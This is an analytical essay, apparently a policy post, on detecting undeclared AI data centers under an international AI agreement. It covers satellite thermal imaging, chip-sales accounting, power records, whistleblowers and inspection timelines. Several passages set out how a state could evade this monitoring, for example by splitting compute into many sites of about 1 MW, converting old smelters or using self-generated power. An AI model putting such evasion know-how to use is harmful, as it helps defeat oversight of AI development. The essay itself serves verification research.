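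The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal pictures with 3.5 m pixels, including at night. Analysts could use them to distinguish cooling equipment from the roof around it. SatVu (2025), the satellite's operator, had earlier published a thermal picture of a large computing site in Texas at the same resolution. It showed warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards in the parts of the site that were in use. The site turned out to be a bitcoin mine, so such a picture can show that a site is running without showing what it computes.

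HotSat-2 is less suited to detecting seawater cooling. Teague and colleagues point out that it lacks the pair of infrared bands that other satellites use to correct for water vapor, so it can't measure sea temperature accurately. The missing correction matters much less when comparing a chiller with the roof next to it.

Analysts could also look for steady heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. Checking a building for this would take several thermal images at different hours. A satellite operator could easily schedule them for one suspect building, but scheduling them for every large building in a country would be much harder.

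One study seems to suggest that coarse thermal images could reveal data centers by the warming around them. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) examined surface temperatures on a 500 m grid at more than 6,000 sites outside dense cities. It found an average rise of about 2 degrees when data centers began operating, and some warming as far as 10 km away.

Waste heat probably did not cause this. The blogger Andy Masley objects that a roof or a parking lot gets much hotter in the sun than the grass it replaced, so any new building would raise the average temperature of a pixel. He also calculated that even if all the heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground within 1.6 km, each square meter would receive 12.5 watts, while keeping the surface 1.5 degrees warmer takes at least 15. Most of the heat actually rises or blows away, and he estimates that waste heat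 could explain only 1 to 3 percent of the warming. He could not explain why the temperature jumped when the sites opened instead of rising gradually during construction.

The measurements near Phoenix support Masley. Researchers drove cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of the four sites between June and October 2025. The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 degrees warmer on average and 2.2 degrees warmer at most, and the researchers could detect the effect only up to about 500 m from the site. Waste heat would have to travel through the air to warm the ground 10 km away, so the satellite study was probably measuring new buildings and roads, and an analyst who relied on it would find construction of all kinds, not just data centers.

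### Finding a site nobody has announced

Most of this evidence comes from data centers that the analysts already knew about, so it shows more about how well outsiders can monitor a known site than about whether they would discover a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists says that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings may look too much like other large buildings.

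Epoch AI finds sites mostly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. It then uses permits to fill in details that pictures cannot show. In the United States, an air-quality permit may list every backup generator, and some applications include blueprints. A government that built a secret data center would publish none of this.

Some of Epoch AI's discoveries come closer to a real search. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. In both cases they had a small area to search, and in Mississippi they knew whose buildings to look for. The analysts who picked Fordow out of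 two candidate tunnels in September 2009 had similar help.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Sites may be missing simply because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent ones and has covered the United States most thoroughly. Even the best public database can therefore omit large amounts of computing capacity that nobody is trying to hide.

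Software might help with the search. *How to Catch a GPU* reports results from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to detect data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Its usefulness in a national search would also depend on how many factories and warehouses it wrongly flagged, since these far outnumber data centers.

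The paper attributes the failures below 10 MW to the cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. They look odd on a 2,000-square-meter building, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container.

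A state could therefore make the cooling inconspicuous by splitting a 100 MW data center into a hundred sites of 1 MW, each using about as much power as Fordow. It would then have to supply and guard a hundred buildings. The accelerators would also have to exchange results over many kilometers, which would slow most kinds of training unless engineers redesigned the process to need less communication.

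## Whether a hidden data center would be recognized in time

Satellites would photograph a new above-ground 100 MW data center many times before it opened, but analysts might not recognize it. They noticed the Fordow site about two years before they learned what it was for, even though the equipment inside had only one plausible use. A data center could be harder to identify than Fordow, even if it is easier to see, because many lawful buildings use as much electricity and the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

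### Other buildings that use as much power

Even a small aluminum smelter, making about 60,000 tonnes a year, draws about 100 MW, because each tonne takes about 14,000 kWh. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that smelters and desalination plants need about as much power as large data centers. It presents this as good news, because public satellite images show the transmission lines to such plants. But an analyst who finds such a line can't tell from the line alone which of the three it supplies.

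Cryptocurrency mines resemble a hidden data center even more closely, since they also consist of computers and fans that run day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a U.S. government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

Smaller sites have many more look-alikes. The table follows the same paper, which assumes about 1 kW per H100, though other estimates are as high as 1.3 or 1.5 kW. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work.

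| Power | H100-equivalents | Similar sites | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines, cloud campuses | Hard to conceal, but outsiders could not rule it out |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above this size, plus paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | Poor |
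| 0.1 MW | 100 | Millions of commercial customers in the United States alone | Close to none |

The 10 MW limit rests on Clymer's classifier alone, and the paper acknowledges that intelligence agencies may do better.

Analysts could rule out some of the other 100 MW facilities that might be mistaken for an AI data center. An aluminum smelter takes in trainloads of alumina and sends out metal. A cryptocurrency mine usually has few standby generators, because its owner loses only some income in a power cut. An ordinary cloud data center is much harder to rule out, since it may have the same halls, coolers and generators as one that trains AI models.

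Secrecy would not be much of a clue either. Technology companies often ask landowners and local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025). One farmer refused to sign or sell, and five months later officials said at a public meeting that developers were considering his county for a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) also describes closed negotiations as common. A fenced building whose owner won't say what it is for may therefore be an ordinary commercial project. An anti-aircraft battery beside the building would be harder to explain, but a government that had studied Fordow would probably not put one there.

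### The same chips for permitted and forbidden work

Once somebody reported cascade piping inside Fordow, there was little doubt that it was an enrichment plant. But a technician at a data center could accurately report 60,000 accelerators without knowing what they were computing. The accelerators might be running a model that answers questions for millions of users, which an agreement would probably allow, or training one that the agreement prohibited.

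In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computing capacity and sometimes keep the arrangement secret. Epoch AI's statistics assign rented capacity to the cloud company that provides it, so a list of chip owners doesn't necessarily show who is training models.

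A facility's use can also change without construction. At Natanz, the cameras would have recorded a switch to weapons-grade uranium. But the operator of a suitable data center could switch from serving users to training by running different software, and satellite images would show the same fans running.

An agreement could avoid much of this problem by requiring states to declare every large group of AI chips. Outsiders would then only have to show that a building held undeclared chips, whatever the chips were computing. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any group with more capacity than 16 H100s. A duty to report a data center at the decision to build it, like the one in modified Code 3.1, would make an undeclared site a violation from that point, so governments could object before any chips were installed.

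### Evidence from chips and power

Governments would still need to learn what was in the building. Records of chip sales are the most promising substitute for a human source, because few companies can make the best chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. Inspectors would then visit sites where the records and declarations did not match.

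Public accounts of who owns AI chips have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* used Epoch AI data that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. The paper estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million, and it uses that figure as a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, because a million H100-equivalents of current chips would fill about eleven 100 MW sites.

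Bookkeeping errors can also distort the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. That error was as large as the whole quantity that might be hidden. Governments with access to company records should do better, but their counts would have to be accurate to within about half a percent to rule out one 100 MW site.

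Smuggling makes the accounts less reliable. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Washington research group CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. That range runs from too few chips to fill a 100 MW site to enough for several. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. But a government hiding a data center could stop publishing the records that made this possible.

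Like the uranium accounts at Natanz, chip records can show that something is missing but not where it went. Unlike pictures, they could also rule out a large hidden site. If they showed convincingly that only 5,000 chips were missing, that would be too few for a hidden site of 100 MW.

Electricity records could help narrow the search. A data center's demand is high and fairly constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Scher and colleagues think that governments would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But the utility has to cooperate, and the government under suspicion may own it. A site could also stay out of the utility's records by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts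 of electricity, enough for a data center with 100,000 H100s.

Suppliers of transformers and chillers might give earlier warning, since builders must order large equipment well before they install it. The White House hinted at similar evidence for Fordow. An order for 100 MW of cooling equipment with no known customer would be worth investigating, though a transformer order alone would not identify a data center.

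### People, communications and inspectors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and official interviews as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. The likelihood that such a person comes forward depends partly on how many people know the secret:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

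Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about the site has a 0.1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance of at least one report within a year is then 5 percent with 50 people, 39 percent with 500, and 86 percent with 2,000. If the 500 people finish the site in four months, the chance of a report during construction is 15 percent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but fear of being executed, as Akbari was, could silence all of them at once.

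Most of the workers, such as electricians and truck drivers, would know that they were building a data center, but only a few researchers and officials might know what it was going to train. This is another advantage of an agreement that requires data centers to be declared, because an electrician could then report a violation without knowing anything about the software.

Intercepting communications could reveal plans or purchases, as it reportedly did at Fordow. Monitoring the data center's own network traffic would be less useful. During training, chips exchange updates to the model, but this distinctive traffic stays on the site's internal network. *How to Catch a GPU* describes the external traffic as modest and intermittent, and a careful operator could remove even that.

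In a day, inspectors could count the accelerators and look at the network, much as their predecessors found mounting pads and cold traps at Fordow. It would be much harder to work out what the chips had computed the month before. In December 2026 the blogger David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking this were not ready. He thought that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Shutting them down would be expensive but easy to verify at declared sites, because inspectors can tell whether a data center is switched off.

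Inspectors also need to know where a site is and have permission to enter it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking what declared chips are doing, leaves unknown data centers out of scope. When a reader objected, the author agreed that unknown data centers were an important problem but thought the solutions were mostly political. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into Pickaxe Mountain supports that view.

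### What the verification proposals expect

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) concluded that no verification method was foolproof but that several together could cover one another's weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposed six layers of verification. One uses security features on the chips, others use monitoring devices outside them, and the rest depend on people, including inspectors and whistleblowers. Most of this work concerns data centers that inspectors already know about. For undeclared ones, Baker and colleagues propose using supplier information, satellites, inspections and whistleblowers, but they accept that a hidden site with strong security would remain hard to find.

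The arithmetic of combined methods looks encouraging at first. If three methods each missed 40 percent of hidden sites, and their failures were independent, all three would miss only 6 percent:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

But the failures would probably be correlated. A state that makes its own chips, generates its own power and tightly controls its workers can keep chip records, grid data and whistleblowers from revealing a data center. The methods would work best against a company or small state that had to buy everything abroad, and worst against a large state with its own industry.

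More recent work has concentrated on how to find hidden sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms, with a separate group for covert projects, but it ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits and doesn't estimate how often each would succeed. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the size limit falls. According to the paper, outsiders would probably find most sites down to 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but could miss deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

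The paper also argues, more hopefully, that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, a state could hide only the chips it had diverted before the agreement began. Inspectors would then be searching for a fixed stock of aging hardware, and each year without a discovery would give them more time to search without giving the state more chips.

The most specific estimate of that stock comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. A reader quoted the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by co-author Thomas Larsen. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its policies well. China then obtains between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of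 the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

With the most efficient current equipment, that many would need about 1,700 MW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt had risen by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall to about 700 MW by 2029, so China would have to hide the equivalent of seven 100 MW sites.

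The estimate covers only the diversion of chips and does not account for the chance that someone finds the sites later. It also requires unambiguous evidence, a demanding standard, since the United States could have strong suspicions without it. Larsen wrote that the team had disagreed about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain. The figures are best read as informed guesses by people who favor such a deal and still expect some cheating.

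Some monitoring would not need a treaty. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing capacity on their own, as the three governments did when they identified Fordow through their own intelligence work.

### How much warning there would be

The agencies had plenty of time to recognize Fordow. They watched it for about three years before disclosing it, and Iran didn't start enriching uranium there until more than two years after that. Data centers go up faster. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI calculated that one building took a year and eight months from its foundation.

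Some projects have been faster still. The closest in size to the 100 MW example is the Chinese company Envision's Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia. Its 120 MW first phase was ready within a year, according to *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026), which reports on a visit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Converting an existing building can take only months. xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days inside a former appliance factory in Memphis.

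We can estimate how long governments would have to decide what they were looking at:

time for judgment = construction time − time to notice − time to get inspectors in

Suppose satellites photograph the site once a month and analysts need two pictures to be sure something has changed. Noticing a change then takes up to two months. Allowing another two months for access is fairly optimistic, because inspectors took five weeks to reach Fordow after Iran's letter even with Iran's consent. The last column shows how long each site would have run before disclosure if governments took three years, as they did at Fordow.

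| Project | Months to operation | Months left for judgment | Months running before disclosure at Fordow's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, converted factory | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| Envision, first phase | At most 12 | At most 8 | At least 24 |
| Building timed by Epoch AI | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Slowest large site tracked by Epoch AI | 43 | 39 | 0 |

Only the slowest site would have left the agencies as much time as they spent on Fordow. For the others, weekly pictures would cut the time to notice to two weeks, which would add only about six weeks for judgment. That matters for a four-month conversion, but much less for a 20-month project. Sentinel-2 already photographs most land about every five days in clear weather, which is often enough to catch new construction on open ground. Detecting the conversion of an existing building takes sharper pictures, because the building's outline may not change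 at all.

The calculation also overestimates the time available, because it counts from when construction becomes visible. A new hall looks like a warehouse until crews install the cooling and electrical equipment. If that happens two-thirds of the way through a one-year project, four months remain. A month between pictures and two months to get access would use up three of them, leaving one month to reach a judgment. The 20-month project would leave a little under four months.

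Governments could not build a case like the one against Fordow in a month. They would need to have started earlier, from evidence such as missing chips or unexplained orders, and use the pictures to confirm their suspicion. They could also accept less certainty than in 2009, when the three governments were preparing a public accusation. Under an agreement with routine inspections, a request to look inside a building could be based on much weaker evidence, and a mistaken request would waste little more than a day of the inspectors' time.

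How much a delay would matter after the site opened depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposals often limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and 40 percent of that is a reasonable rate for a well-run cluster. A 100 MW site with the capacity of 90,000 H100s would therefore perform:

90,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10^19 operations per second

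*How to Catch a GPU* lists limits ranging from 10^24 operations, in MIRI's draft, to 10^27, in two other proposals. The site would pass the lowest limit in about eight hours and an intermediate limit of 10^25 in a little over three days. Reaching 10^27 would take more than ten months, close to the eleven months that Fordow would have needed to make material for one bomb. Under a strict agreement, governments would therefore have to recognize the site before it opened, while a looser one would give them most of a year after it opened.

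### Whether secrecy is practical

A state would probably struggle to hide a data center of 100 MW or more. The owner would have to obtain around 100,000 chips from a closely watched industry, supply the power, get rid of the heat and employ hundreds of people, and each of these gives outsiders another chance to detect the site. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site of this size as difficult to conceal. A gigawatt site would be even harder to hide, because it would need ten times as many chips and there would be far fewer similar buildings for it to blend in with.

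Reusing industrial buildings weakens this argument most for data centers of about 10 to a few hundred megawatts. A closed smelter may already have a large substation and a plausible reason for using it, so no one would see a new power line or newly cleared land. Colossus shows that such a conversion can be fast, but it was never secret. Its grid connection in Memphis was also too small at first, so xAI needed conspicuous gas turbines. A converted factory still needs new cooling equipment and a delivery of chips, so analysts would get their best evidence more from records and people than from the building.

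Building a data center underground would hide its halls but not its heat. Teague and colleagues think an underground data center would be much easier to maintain than one on the seabed, and perhaps easier to find once finished. They think a seabed site for 100,000 H100-equivalents is feasible only under demanding conditions.

The strongest argument that a hidden data center would not be recognized in time is that its computing could be spread across sites smaller than 10 MW. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them. It pointed out that this undermines policies that rely on monitoring large data centers. Satellites could still search for ten sites of 10 MW, but a hundred sites of 1 MW would each resemble a supermarket.

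A dispersed project offers more chances of discovery, though. As an invented example, if outsiders had a 10 percent chance of finding each of ten sites in a year, they would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. With a hundred sites and only a 2 percent chance for each, they would have an 87 percent chance. Finding one small site would stop very little of the work, but it could expose the project and give inspectors a reason to look elsewhere, as well as equipment and staff to trace. Dispersal makes most sense for a state that can explain each site as something ordinary.

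A hidden data center could also become smaller over time. At the rate of improvement reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, work that needs 100 MW would need only 10 MW after about eight years. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a state would have to keep using the ones it had hidden and could not benefit from this improvement. But inspectors could not prevent it from using better training methods, which need fewer calculations to reach a given ability. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s takes such progress into account. A cluster that small fits in two or three servers and draws about as much power as a few electric ovens, so searchers could hope to find it only through chip records or somebody who knew about it.
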